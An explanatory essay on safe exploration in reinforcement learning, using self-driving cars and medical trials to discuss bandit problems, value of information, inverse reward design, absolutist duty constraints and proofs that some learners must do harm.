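# Safe exploration in self-driving cars and medical trials

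## Learning by acting when an action may do harm

Safe exploration is the problem of how a system can learn from its own actions without doing serious harm. Computer scientists named the problem in their work on robots and learning software, but doctors have faced it for much longer, because someone has to be the first to take each new drug.

Suppose a self-driving car is on a city street at dusk, and its cameras and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) detect something low and pale in the lane ahead. The software cannot tell whether it is a fallen person or an empty bag. The car's objective, meaning everything its makers want it to achieve or avoid, includes keeping people unhurt. Driving on would certainly reveal what is in the lane, but only on impact, when it would be too late to protect a person.

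Suppose a doctor can choose between an established treatment that cures about 60 patients in 100 and an untested one that may be better or worse. The established treatment looks like the better choice for the current patient. But if every doctor always chooses it for that reason, nobody learns how well the new treatment works, and if the new one is better, all later patients get the worse treatment.

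### How a system improves by acting

Reinforcement learning trains software by letting it act and scoring the results. The software observes its situation and picks an action using its policy, the rule for what to do in each situation. It then receives a score and adjusts the policy so that high-scoring actions become more likely. The software isn't given the right action, and it doesn't learn how the actions it didn't take would have scored.

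At every step, a learner must choose between exploitation and exploration. Exploitation is taking the action that looks best on present knowledge. Exploration is taking an action partly to learn what it does, even though another looks better. Pure exploitation can fail because it may never test a better action. Suppose a doctor knows that an established treatment cures 60% of patients, but knows nothing about a new one and regards every cure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. Her best estimate for the new treatment is then 50%, so if she only exploits, she will never prescribe it, even though her own beliefs imply a 40% chance that it is better. Trying it on one patient would raise her estimate to two thirds if the patient were cured and lower it to one third if not.

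Researchers call this a bandit problem, after the slot machine. The chooser repeatedly picks among options of unknown quality and sees only the result of the option picked. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, lists clinical trials among its applications. The usual measure of success is regret, the total shortfall against always having chosen the best option, though some work measures the shortfall against an expert adviser instead. If the new treatment cures 70 in 100 patients and the standard one cures 60, a doctor who never tries the new one has a regret of ten expected cures over a hundred patients. If she gives each treatment to twenty patients, and the results lead her to give the better one to the remaining sixty, her regret is two. But if the new treatment cures only 40 in 100, never trying it leaves her with no regret, while the same comparison gives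 her a regret of four. The value of information is how much better she expects her later decisions to be because of what she learns, before subtracting the cures lost in learning it.

The simplest way to make software explore is to have it act at random a small share of the time. This method is called epsilon-greedy, where epsilon is the random share. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, describes a version in which an epsilon of 0.1 means that the software takes the best-looking action 90% of the time and a different action, chosen at random, 10% of the time.

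Epsilon-greedy exploration ignores how bad the other actions look when it picks one at random. *Reinforcement Learning* gives an example with two actions, in which the software picks at random 10% of the time and the random pick can also land on the best action. The worse-looking action gets a 5% chance whether the estimated scores are 4.9 and 5.1 or 1 and 9. Boltzmann exploration instead ties each action's chance to its estimated score, so the action scored 1 is almost never chosen over the one scored 9. This helps once the software has a decent estimate, but its estimate for an action it has never tried may be only a guess.

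Suppose a car using the random rule chooses ten times a second among five actions: hold course, brake, accelerate, swerve left and swerve right. If the random draw covers all five, the car swerves left by chance once in fifty decisions, or about every five seconds.

Mistakes matter little in a video game. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper that set out five practical research problems about accidents in machine learning, observed that there is a limit to how badly an Atari game can go, since the player only loses some points or takes some damage. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, found that nearly all of the field's mathematical theory assumes a learner can recover from any error, because losses are limited, the world resets after each attempt, or the learner can always get back to where it was. Under those assumptions, the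 learner can try everything and make up the losses later.

A road allows irreversible harm, that is, harm after which no later action can restore what was lost. As Liaw and Plaut put it, a car cannot make up for a deadly crash by driving more safely afterwards. An executive at Waymo, the robotaxi company that began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, made the point more bluntly in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026): physical AI has no reload button, and "you have to deal with the consequences of it". (He was arguing against competitors' designs at the time, but the remark holds for his own company's cars as well.)

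### Not knowing the case, and not knowing what an action does

A self-driving car and a doctor testing a new treatment face different kinds of uncertainty. The car lacks information about the case in front of it, such as whether an object is a person, although the effects of hitting a person are well known. The doctor may know everything about her patient but not what the treatment generally does to people with this disease. Each can also face the other kind of uncertainty. A car may lack data on whether a certain braking pattern works on ice, and a doctor may be unsure which disease her patient has.

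*Reinforcement Learning* treats uncertainty about the facts of a case and uncertainty about what an action does as separate problems, which it calls state uncertainty and model uncertainty. It discusses the trade-off between exploration and exploitation under model uncertainty. A piece from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, on a textbook about decision-making algorithms, adds uncertainty about how others will respond, which can be of either kind. Not knowing whether the driver in the next lane is looking at her phone is state uncertainty, while not knowing how drivers in general react to a car that edges into their lane is model uncertainty.

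The standard way for software to learn a fact about a particular case is to keep a set of probabilities and update them with each observation. Suppose the car starts with a 10% probability that the shape is a person, and then the shape shifts. If a fallen person would move like that 80% of the time, and a bag on a still evening 20% of the time, the probability that it is a person rises to about 31% (0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18)), and the car has not had to move any closer. However, software does not necessarily learn to seek such evidence. *Reinforcement Learning* notes that policies with a memory of past observations typically do not plan actions to gather information, because they do not explicitly represent uncertainty.

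Knowledge that applies to later cases is worth much more than knowledge about a single case. If a car drives on toward an unidentified shape and it turns out to be a bag, the car has learned only what that shape was. What a doctor learns by trying a treatment can help every later patient with the disease. Many shapes together can teach the car's software what bags look like, but developers can get that knowledge from recordings of objects that cars stopped for or passed at a distance. Taking a risk to gain knowledge is therefore much easier to justify when the knowledge will apply to later cases, and even then only if there is no safer way to get it.

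### Watching, probing and running the risk

Watching is often a safer way to learn. The car can slow down while its sensors collect more views of the shape. This takes time and can cause accidents, since a car that brakes hard for every bag will eventually be hit from behind. Similarly, a doctor can read the laboratory results and follow patients who are already taking the drug elsewhere.

Probing is taking a small action to reveal something hidden. A car can brake lightly on an empty stretch of wet road to measure the road's grip, or move a little towards the next lane to see whether the driver there is attentive. A doctor can start with a small dose to see how a patient responds. The risk of a probe depends on the circumstances, so a brake test that is harmless on an empty road is dangerous when a lorry is close behind.

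Driving on into the shape is different, because the car would get its information by taking the risk that its objective forbids. Amodei and colleagues ask whether someone who wants to learn about tigers should buy a tiger or a book about tigers. A person needs very little prior knowledge to see that the book is safer, and they thought that machines should often be able to identify the safer action with similarly little knowledge.

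Existing knowledge is not always enough in medicine. Researchers can find out whether a treatment cures people only by giving it to patients, so some patients in a trial will get the worse treatment. This is the main reason the same person can accept a medical trial and reject an experiment by a self-driving car. Another reason is that patients can agree to take part in a trial, while nobody asks pedestrians for their consent to the car's experiment.

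A learner can also ask a mentor, which may be a person or a system, what to do instead of trying an action itself. Liaw and Plaut doubt that every deployed system can have a mentor, and Amodei and colleagues worried that a learner may need to take exploratory actions too often, or too fast, for people to judge them. DeepMind (2019) pointed out that existing methods of learning from human feedback relied on people judging what the software had already done, so it had to enter an unsafe situation before anyone could mark it as unsafe.

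### Where a driving system explores

Developers let self-driving software learn from random swerves and crashes only in simulators. They give it less freedom to experiment at each step from the simulator towards the public road.

Waymo (2026) describes its software as driving billions of miles in virtual worlds, where it encounters difficult situations long before it does on real streets. To learn by acting, the software needs simulated traffic that reacts to it. A later post by Waymo (2026) contrasts two designs. An open-loop simulation replays recorded traffic, so if the simulated car brakes, the other cars still move exactly as they did in the recording. In a closed-loop simulation, the surrounding cars respond, so the software can learn the effects of its braking. Waymo therefore calls the closed loop essential for reinforcement learning, which its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous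 Driving* (2025) lists as part of how it trains its driving software.

All this depends on how closely the simulator resembles the real world. The differences between them, called the simulation gap, can make a policy trained in one fail in the other. Waabi, another developer, claims a realism score of 99.7% for its simulator, according to Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026). The score measures how similarly the software drives in both settings. It comes from Waabi's own test, and outsiders cannot tell from it how the simulator handles rare cases that nobody thought to compare. Waymo claims, based on internal benchmarks, that its own simulator is the most realistic to date, but it shares no comparable measurement. Amodei and colleagues expected that some real-world exploration would probably always be necessary.

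Developers can test a car on a closed track with real tyres and real ice, using dummies in place of pedestrians. They then test it on public roads with a safety driver who can take over. At this stage the software mostly exploits, meaning that it drives as well as it can, and learning comes from the situations it happens to meet. People are still at risk. In 2018, a test car with a safety driver on board killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. According to UN News (2026), a new United Nations regulation requires evidence from simulation, track testing and real-world trials, and requires manufacturers to keep monitoring performance after deployment.

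Learning continues after a self-driving car enters service. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) says that the company applies twelve acceptance criteria before it releases a safety-relevant software update, opens a new area or introduces a new vehicle. By the company's account, people review what it has learned from the fleet's experience before a major change reaches the road. Waymo's description of its own procedure does not by itself show how well the criteria work.

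### The problem as researchers stated it in 2011 and 2016

The brake test has been an example in this field since at least 2011, when Moldovan and Abbeel wrote in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* that a self-driving car would have to check its brakes when it met rain or snow, but should do so only when that was safe. (A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of step-by-step choice, in which each action leads to the next situation with some probability.) They offered several meanings of "safe". A robot searching earthquake rubble should always be able to get back to where it started. A chemical plant that experiments with its settings should keep its expected revenue above a minimum. A robot helicopter should stay within speed and angle limits set by experienced pilots.

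The earthquake version was tested on small artificial maps, where the simulated explorer could drop down any cliff but could climb only one level at a time. With a standard method, which treats the unknown as promising, the explorer went down into places it could not leave. With the proposed method, it first checked that there was a way back, and it still mapped all the ground from which it could return.

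Moldovan and Abbeel's paper sets two different safety standards. They wanted the helicopter to avoid crashes because repairs are expensive, but they accepted a low probability of a crash, since nobody can rule out every accident. They wrote that the car, however, should not compromise passenger safety "at any time". Their method guarantees safety only with a high probability that the user chooses, which meets the standard for the helicopter but not the one for the car.

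Amodei and colleagues asked in 2016 how to keep exploratory actions from having bad or irrecoverable consequences that outweigh the long-term value of exploring. Their example was an office cleaning robot, which should experiment with ways of mopping but should never put a wet mop into an electrical outlet. They agreed that engineers can prevent this with a hand-written rule when few things can go wrong and the designers know them all, but they expected this approach to fail for a system that runs a power grid, where nobody can list every possible disaster.

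There is still disagreement about when a learner may risk harm to gain knowledge. One position is that some risks may never be taken for this purpose. Its defenders have to specify which risks they mean, because a car that accepted no risk at all could not drive. A second position is that the risk should be weighed against what the learner stands to gain, which requires estimating harms that nobody has yet seen. Liaw and Plaut argue for a third, that a learner without enough evidence should hold back or ask. But holding back can also do harm. A car that stops suddenly on a motorway can cause a crash, and a doctor who waits for certainty leaves current patients with the older treatment.

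Several kinds of evidence bear on this dispute. Researchers can use decision theory to calculate whether a piece of information is worth a given risk, once someone has put figures on both. A mathematical proof applies to every learner that meets its assumptions, but it doesn't establish whether a real car meets them. Tests in simulation show how a method behaves when mistakes harm no one. Clinical trials provide the longest record of learning at some risk to real people, under rules that limit the risk. Crash investigators can reconstruct what one car detected and did in the seconds before a crash, but estimating how often such events happen requires fleet records covering a great many miles, because serious crashes are rare. Surveys and consent rules address who is willing to bear the risk and who has been asked, which driving data cannot settle.

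## Decision theory: when information is worth the risk of getting it

Decision theory is the study of how to choose when the results are uncertain. Its standard rule is to take the action with the highest expected value, which is the sum of the values of the action's possible results, each multiplied by its probability. The value of information is the expected value of deciding after learning something, minus that of deciding now. The information is worth getting if its value exceeds what is lost in getting it.

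### Free information

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a note proving that free information never lowers expected value. He was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why someone betting on a horse should prefer a probability based on many facts about the race to one based on a single fact, if each is correct relative to its evidence. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces versions of Good's answer to an unpublished note by the philosopher Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

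The proof compares choosing now with choosing after an experiment. Someone who chooses now must pick one action and keep it whatever the experiment would have shown. Someone who waits can pick the best action for each result. She could still pick the same action every time, so waiting cannot lower her expectation. In symbols, let g(k, j) be the probability of result k multiplied by the expected value of action j given that result. Then

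Σₖ maxⱼ g(k, j) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ g(k, j)

where the left side is the value of waiting and the right side is the value of choosing now. The two are equal only if a single action is at least as good as any other whatever the experiment shows. In that case the information is worth exactly nothing, because it could not have improved the decision.

Good added a condition, "provided that the cost is negligible". Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, points out that the experiment also must not change the facts that matter to the decision, or the actions available afterwards. He illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello, who has to keep a match dry, lights it to check that it is dry. A car that drives into a shape to find out what it is also violates this condition.

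The chooser must also be certain that she will learn correctly from the result and then act on it. Skyrms imagines a compulsive loser who draws the right conclusion from every experiment and then picks the worst action. Learning software can also fail to meet this condition, since a bad update can leave it with a worse policy than before. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the theorem's conclusion "clearly false" and examines what the proof assumes.

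Learning by acting usually breaks at least one of these conditions. The learner has to accept the action's consequences to get the information, and an irreversible action can remove the choices that the information would have improved. Good's theorem therefore does not justify exploration in every case, and someone has to assess the possible harm each time.

### The shape in the road, with numbers

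Suppose a car detects something low and pale in its lane at dusk, with a 5% chance that it is a person and a 95% chance that it is a bag. We assign invented losses of 10,000 to hitting a person, 1 to stopping, 0.2 to slowing down to look, and 0 to driving over a bag. Slowing down shows which it is in time for the car to stop.

| Action | Cost if a person (5%) | Cost if a bag (95%) | Expected cost |
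|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 10,000 | 0 | 500 |
| Stop | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Slow down, look, then stop only for a person | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.25 |

If the car could not look, it should stop, for a loss of 1. If it could identify the shape without any loss, it would stop only for a person, and its expected loss would be 0.05. The information is therefore worth 0.95, which is more than the loss of 0.2 from getting it. Driving on would also reveal what the shape was, but that information would be worth nothing because it would come too late to change the decision.

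The case against driving on doesn't depend much on the figure for hitting a person, because driving on beats looking only if hitting a person is less than five times as bad as stopping. The probability that a person is there matters more. With these figures, looking is the best option when that probability is between about 1 in 50,000 and 80%. Above 80%, the car should stop without looking, because a look would probably end in a stop anyway. Below 1 in 50,000, the risk is too small to justify slowing down.

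The value of looking depends heavily on the assumption that a look identifies the shape with certainty. Suppose the sensors mistake a person for a bag 1 time in 100. If the look indicates a bag, there is still about a 1 in 1,900 chance that the shape is a person, so driving on would have an expected cost of about 5.3. The car should then stop whatever the look shows, so the look is worthless. To be worth its cost of 0.2, the look would have to miss fewer than about 1 person in 670.

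### One patient and the patients who follow

The doctor's problem has a different answer because her later decisions can use what she learns. Using the earlier cure rates of 60% for the old treatment and an estimated 50% for the new one, trying the new one on one patient reduces the expected number of cures by 0.1.

Half the time, by her own estimate, the patient recovers. Her estimate then rises to two thirds, and she gives the new treatment to everyone else, with an expected gain of 2/3 − 3/5 = 1/15 of a cure per patient. If the patient does not recover, she goes back to the old treatment. With N patients in all, her expected net gain is

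½ × (N − 1) × 1/15 − 0.1 = (N − 1)/30 − 0.1

The test breaks even at four patients and pays above that. With 100 patients, she can expect 3.2 extra cures.

The formula slightly understates the gain because a doctor who keeps watching the results can also switch back later if the new treatment starts to fail. She is treating those patients anyway, so the extra information is free in Good's sense. With exactly four patients, the option to switch back puts her ahead by an average of one thirtieth of a cure.

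Suppose now that the first use carries a one-off expected harm h, measured in cures. It might come from an unexpected reaction that doctors would know how to prevent the next time. The test now pays only if

N − 1 > 30 × (0.1 + h)

A 1% chance of a harm as bad as the loss of 100 cures gives h = 1, and the test is then worthwhile if there are more than 34 patients. If the harm would be ten times as bad, there must be more than 304. By this arithmetic, the benefit to enough later patients can outweigh any finite one-off harm to the first, a conclusion rejected by people who think some risks are never permissible. If the harm instead recurs with every use and is worse each time than the loss of 1/15 of a cure, one recovery isn't enough to make the new treatment look better, so a one-patient test gains nothing however many patients follow.

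A test can also be too small to be useful. If the old treatment cured 70% of patients, one recovery would raise the estimate for the new one only to two thirds, so the doctor would go back to the old treatment whether or not the patient recovered. She would have given one patient a treatment that looked worse and learned nothing she could act on. Two recoveries in a row would raise the estimate to three quarters and change her decision. If she tries the new treatment on a second patient only when the first recovers, the test increases the expected number of recoveries when there are more than fifteen patients in total.

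This is also why a self-driving car has nothing to gain from testing collisions with people. No result could make hitting them the right choice, so the information has no value and doesn't justify even a tiny risk. A real drug trial can be worth its risk because doctors don't know the answer and will prescribe differently once they do. However, the formula adds up cures across all patients, so it doesn't show whether it is fair for the first patient to bear the expected loss while later patients get the gain.

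### When nobody knows what counts as harm

Both calculations assumed that the harm could be quantified. In an unfamiliar situation, a learner may not know whether a result is good or bad, and then maximising expected value does not make it cautious.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a robot that has to reach a target. Its designer writes a reward function, a formula that scores the robot's behaviour, to make it get there quickly and keep off the grass where it can. She doesn't think of lava, so the formula gives lava an arbitrary score. A robot that follows the formula literally may drive through the lava.

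Their remedy is to treat the written formula as evidence of what the designer wanted. The software considers many possible true objectives and works out how well the written formula would have served each one in the environment that the designer had in mind. In their model, the probability that she writes a particular formula, given her true objective, is proportional to

exp(β × expected true value of the behaviour that the formula produces in training)

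where β is higher the better she is at writing formulas. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence, then gives a probability for each possible objective. An objective that favours grass fits badly with a formula that keeps the robot off it. But the training environment contained no lava, so objectives that penalise lava, ignore it or reward it all fit equally well. The robot is left uncertain about lava, as it should be.

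That uncertainty alone doesn't keep the robot out of the lava. In a comment on *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), a post by michaelcohen, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that the expected reward of the lava is still zero. Suppose the lava's score is equally likely to be +10 or −10, and crossing it saves a few steps. A robot that maximises expected value will cross, just as it would if it were certain that the lava was harmless. More generally, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain, such a robot plans with the average of the possible objectives, so their spread doesn't affect what it does.

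The value of information can even give the robot a reason to step onto the lava. If the robot expected to meet lava often and could observe its score after one step, a trial step would look worthwhile, because it could then cross lava in future if the score was good and avoid it otherwise. The doctor reasons the same way about the new treatment, but the robot can use what it learns only if it survives the first step.

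Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore combined their method with risk-averse planning. The software samples possible objectives, scores each route under the objective where it does worst, and picks the route with the highest score. They tried choosing the worst objective once for the whole route and choosing it separately at each step. Choosing it at each step was much more reliable, they think because a single sampled objective then has to give a low score to only one type of terrain.

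Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, because a score is only high or low compared with something. If the designer fixes the starting position's score at zero, the robot tends to stay put when it is very unsure. A reference point taken from the robot's average behaviour in training worked best in the tests. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) also describes using a worst case for each state or route and a comparison with a baseline.

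The tests used small grid maps, with no lava in training and 5% lava afterwards. The risk-averse robot drove into lava less often than the literal one, even when it had no lava detector and had to work from 50 raw measurements of the terrain. Both did worse when a classifier first sorted all terrain into dirt, grass or target, partly because the classifier could label lava as the target. The method also assumes that the objectives the software evaluates include one close to the true objective.

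Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot that plans for the worst will also avoid good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold. This would be a serious drawback in medicine, where a doctor who planned for the worst case would never try a new treatment, since its cure rate might be zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the robot would do better if it used its uncertainty to decide when to ask the designer a question.

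The design in michaelcohen's post makes the pessimism adjustable. The system ranks its models of the world by probability, keeps the most likely ones until they cover a chosen share of the total probability, and plans for the worst of those. Raising the share makes the system more cautious. It tends to hand the decision to a human mentor when the mentor's expected result is better than that worst case. But michaelcohen concedes that it is unclear how useful the system would be once people could be confident it was safe, and Shah notes that it might end up always deferring to the mentor.

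### Duties that outrank value

Another response is to forbid particular acts, however much they might achieve. In *Absolutist AI*, the philosopher Mitchell Barrington (2023) proposes that AI systems should give each act two scores, one for how far it upholds or violates duties such as not killing people, and one for its ordinary value. The system would choose the act with the best duty score and use ordinary value only to break ties.

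Without some adjustment, this rule would stop people from doing almost anything. A drive to the supermarket carries a small chance of killing someone, so staying at home would always score better on duty. Barrington therefore rounds the expected duty score to the nearest multiple of some number. If the expected violation is small enough, it rounds to zero and the choice depends on value.

Barrington's earlier thesis, *Deontological decision theory* (2022), gives figures for a closely related rule that uses a cut-off instead of rounding. Killing one person has a duty score of −10 million, and the rule excludes any act with an expected score below −1,000, which means any act with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing someone. A trip in a well-maintained car with a one-in-a-million risk scores −10, so the rule allows it. The risk still counts at the second stage, so a driver who could take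 an even safer car at no extra cost should do so.

Barrington shows that ignoring all very small probabilities, though simpler, has strange results. A driver who ignored one-in-a-million chances would be indifferent between a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person and the same chance of killing eight billion. Decisions would also depend on how someone divides up the possibilities. In one of his examples, two commanders want to test missiles that each have a 0.4% chance of going astray, and both ignore any possibility with a chance below 0.3%. If it went astray, one missile would hit a building with 100 people inside, so its commander may not fire. The other would hit a building with either 99 or 101 people inside, both equally likely. Its commander faces two possibilities of 0.2% each, ignores both and fires, although her missile is just as dangerous.

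The thesis's rule forbids the car in the dusk example from driving on, because a 5% chance of killing someone is 500 times the limit. Maximising expected value gave the same answer, but the two rules give different answers if someone claims a large enough benefit. Suppose the developer estimated that data from the collision would save its fleet 600 in later costs. Driving on has an expected cost of 500, so a maximiser that accepted the estimate would drive into the shape. Under the thesis's constraint, the car would still stop, however large the claimed saving.

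The estimate of 600 would almost certainly be wrong, since hitting people teaches nothing useful, and protection against such errors is a large part of Barrington's case. He argues that if a system concludes it should kill millions of innocent people, it is much more likely that something is wrong with its objective than that its makers would want the killing. He also argues that a learner loses very little from a ban on extremely harmful acts, because those acts are extremely unlikely to be the best choice.

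That argument about the value of information works well for collisions but less well for medicine. The first test of a drug for a deadly disease may have far more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing the patient, yet the drug may turn out to be the best treatment. To allow the test, an absolutist would have to explain why it does not violate the duty, perhaps by arguing that the patient agreed to the risk.

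### Where to draw the line

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, set out the choices open to anyone who believes in an absolute duty. A duty that forbids every act with any chance of a violation forbids nearly everything, and one that applies only when a violation is certain almost never applies. The remaining option is a probability threshold, but two acts can each fall just below it and together exceed it, so a person may do either one but not both. Huemer's example is criminal punishment. Under any standard of proof short of certainty, a court system that convicts enough people will almost certainly punish someone innocent.

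Barrington says only that the context determines how coarse the rounding should be. For a car, the result depends heavily on what counts as one act. Software that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 an hour. If every decision carried a risk of death just under 1 in 10,000 and the rule checked each one separately, all of them would pass, and the car would kill between three and four people an hour on average.

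Barrington suggests making the rounding finer once the agent has already taken some risk. This prevents anyone from getting around the duty by splitting one killing into many small gambles, but someone has to decide how long the agent should keep counting past risks. The well-maintained car with a one-in-a-million risk per trip reaches a total of 1 in 10,000 after about a hundred trips, or fifty days of commuting. If the count never resets, its owner soon has to stop driving, but if it resets every morning, the risks still add up from day to day. Someone would also have to decide whether a fleet of a thousand cars shares one allowance or each car gets its own. Barrington calls this version of his model a proof of concept, and it leaves these questions open.

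He also shows that his rule violates the sure-thing principle, a basic assumption of standard decision theory. Under this principle, if you ought to do something supposing a fact is true, and also supposing it is false, then you ought to do it even if you don't know which. In his example, Ronnie is pointing a 100-chamber revolver at Amber, with exactly one chamber loaded. If chamber 1 is loaded, pulling the trigger kills Amber, but not pulling it leads to many other deaths. If any other chamber is loaded, pulling the trigger only frightens her, and not pulling it does no harm.

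Ronnie has a duty not to kill but no duty to save lives. If he knew that chamber 1 was loaded, that duty would forbid him to pull the trigger. If he knew that another chamber was loaded, he still should not pull the trigger, because he would frighten Amber for nothing. But if the rounding permits a 1% risk of killing one person, he should pull the trigger as long as he doesn't know which chamber is loaded, because doing so may save many lives.

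Good's theorem fails here as well. If someone offered Ronnie a free look at the chambers, he would end up not pulling the trigger whatever he saw. He currently ranks pulling it higher, so his own rule gives him a reason to refuse the look. That is awkward for a system that is supposed to look before it acts. A robotaxi would rarely face such a choice, because it seldom carries anything that could outweigh the life of a person in the road, but a driverless ambulance with several dying patients might. If the chance of a person ahead were below the limit, the ambulance's own rule would favor not checking, because seeing someone would oblige it to stop.

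Barrington replies that the violation is reasonable for someone who believes in absolute duties. Ronnie's risk of killing Amber is too low for the duty to apply, but the chance that lives depend on his shot still counts. According to well-known arguments, people who break such principles end up with worse outcomes than they could have had. Barrington answers that an absolutist does not judge acts by outcomes alone, and sometimes accepts a worse outcome to keep to a duty. This is a fair answer to the charge of irrationality, but it may give little comfort to the people who bear the worse outcome.

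Some AI researchers expect advanced systems to come under pressure to maximise expected value, which would erode the constraint. Barrington replies that this depends on how developers train them. Developers could score a system on the risks it took as well as on the results. In his example, a system would receive a penalty for prescribing a headache painkiller with a 50% chance of killing the patient, even if the patient survived. Alternatively, developers could train one module to propose the most rewarding actions and another to veto those that carry too much risk, so that the first learned not to propose actions the second would block.

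Both designs need good estimates of risk. Barrington notes that systems ordinarily learn about risk from how often bad results occur, so they might have to learn the probabilities before developers could train them to respect the constraint. An action that nobody has tried has no past results to learn from.

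## Proofs that some learners must do harm, and what asking for help changes

A learner with no past results for an action can find out what it does only by trying it or by getting the information from someone else. Mathematicians have proved that in some idealised settings, trying must do a certain amount of harm. Such a proof covers every learner that meets its assumptions, so better software can't avoid the harm unless an assumption changes.

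### How many patients must get the worse treatment

Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, studied the bandit problem and listed medical treatments among their examples. They proved that a learner that does well on every problem of a given class must keep going back to each worse option. Kaufmann and Garivier (2017), in *Learning the distribution with largest mean*, take "doing well" to mean that regret grows more slowly than any power of the number of rounds, n, however good or bad each option really is. For large n, such a learner must on average choose each worse option at least about

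ln(n) / KL

times, where ln is the natural logarithm. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much evidence one use of the worse option gives, on average, that it is not as good as the best one.

Suppose the best treatment cures 60% of patients and another cures 50%. A doctor who doesn't know this gives the second treatment to a patient. If the patient recovers, that is slight evidence for a cure rate of 60%, which makes a recovery 1.2 times as likely as a rate of 50% does. If the patient doesn't recover, that is slight evidence for 50%, which makes a failure 1.25 times as likely. Statisticians add up evidence of this kind by taking the logarithms of the ratios. Since the true rate is 50%, recoveries and failures are equally common, and each patient adds an average of

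KL = ½ ln(1.25) − ½ ln(1.2) ≈ 0.0204

in favour of the truth. One divided by 0.0204 is about 49, so the doctor must give the worse treatment to about 49 × ln(n) patients. With 10,000 patients that comes to roughly 450, at a cost of about 45 cures.

The figure is only illustrative, because the bound is asymptotic. It describes what happens as n grows without limit and guarantees nothing about exactly 10,000 patients. The formula also gives very different figures for other cure rates.

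| Cure rate of the worse treatment (best: 60%) | KL | ln(10,000) / KL | Cures lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.0811 | 114 | 23 |
| 50% | 0.0204 | 451 | 45 |
| 55% | 0.0051 | 1,790 | 89 |
| 59% | 0.0002 | 44,300 | not meaningful |

In the last row, the formula requires more patients than there are. Kaufmann and Garivier warn that the bound is not very interesting for a limited number of rounds when two options are nearly equal. They also give a bound that holds for any number of patients. Whatever strategy the doctor uses, there is some set of cure rates for which she can expect to lose at least √(Kn)/20 cures, where K is the number of treatments. For two treatments and 10,000 patients, that is about seven cures.

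The proof of the Lai-Robbins bound compares the real world, where the second treatment cures 50% of patients, with an imagined one that differs only in that this treatment cures slightly more than 60%. A doctor who does well on every problem must give the treatment to few patients in the real world and to nearly everyone in the other. She can tell the worlds apart only by the treatment's results. To reduce her chance of confusing them to around 1 in n, she needs about ln(n) units of evidence, and each patient who gets the treatment adds only 0.0204.

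A doctor who never tries the new treatment avoids this harm but does badly whenever the new treatment is better, so the theorem doesn't apply to her. Prior knowledge can also prevent the harm. As *Explore First, Exploit Next* (2016) notes, the bound is void if no option in the class could be better than the best one available. If the doctor knew that no treatment for the disease could cure more than 60% of patients, and she had one that cured 60%, she would have no reason to keep testing others.

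The number of patients who get the worse treatment never stops growing, but by the formula their share falls from 4.5% of 10,000 patients to less than 0.07% of a million. Lai and Robbins also found a rule that does no worse than the bound in the long run. According to *On Lai's Upper Confidence Bound in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), their paper introduced the upper confidence bound, which is the highest quality an option could plausibly have, given the data. A doctor who uses such a rule picks the treatment with the highest upper confidence bound. She returns from time to time to treatments she has rarely tried, because their bounds stay high.

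### Traps

In a bandit problem, a bad choice gives one patient a less effective treatment but leaves the same options open for the next patient. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a simple example of an irreversible choice. In one environment, action a earns the learner one point each time, while action b puts it in a state where it earns nothing forever. In a second environment, the two actions are swapped. The learner can't tell which environment it is in before its first choice, so every possible learner does badly in at least one of them, and its losses there keep growing for as long as it runs.

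Kosoy calls a state with no way out a trap. Algorithms are usually designed on the assumption that a learner can recover from any error, and she points out that if such algorithms explore at random, they eventually enter every trap they encounter. She thinks this is unacceptable for surgery, rescue work or an expensive spacecraft, unless a simulator can reproduce everything that matters about the real world.

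### A learner that has to try everything

Regret may be too strict a measure where there are traps, because it counts everything the learner loses after falling into one. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, therefore examined a weaker standard called asymptotic optimality. An agent meets it by eventually doing as well as any policy could from the situation the agent has reached. A car that has wrecked itself meets this standard, because no policy could do better from there. But the agent must meet it with probability 1 in every computable environment, meaning every world whose probabilities a computer program could calculate.

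Cohen and colleagues proved that if an agent has even this weaker guarantee and the real environment meets one condition, then any event, however harmful, will with probability 1 either happen or become inaccessible to the agent. An event is inaccessible if, after some point, the agent never again has a recognisable opportunity to bring it about with even a small fixed probability.

Their main example is the agent's own destruction. An agent with the guarantee either gets destroyed or loses the ability to destroy itself. They call the second outcome incapacitation because a capable agent in the real world can normally find some way to destroy itself, though they grant that the word would be odd for a chess program, which never had that ability. The theorem doesn't depend on how destruction is defined, and it also covers harm to others. A car with this guarantee would eventually either kill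 a pedestrian or lose every opportunity to do so.

The proof shows that the agent can never give up any action for good. Suppose a car with the guarantee swerves across the centre line five times on a certain kind of road and then never again, although it keeps meeting such roads. Imagine a world that is identical except that the sixth swerve brings the highest possible reward for ever. A computer program could describe this world, absurd as it is, so the guarantee covers it. Since the car never makes the sixth swerve, it observes the same things and behaves the same way in both worlds. In the imaginary world it misses the highest possible reward on every such road and never becomes optimal, which contradicts the guarantee.

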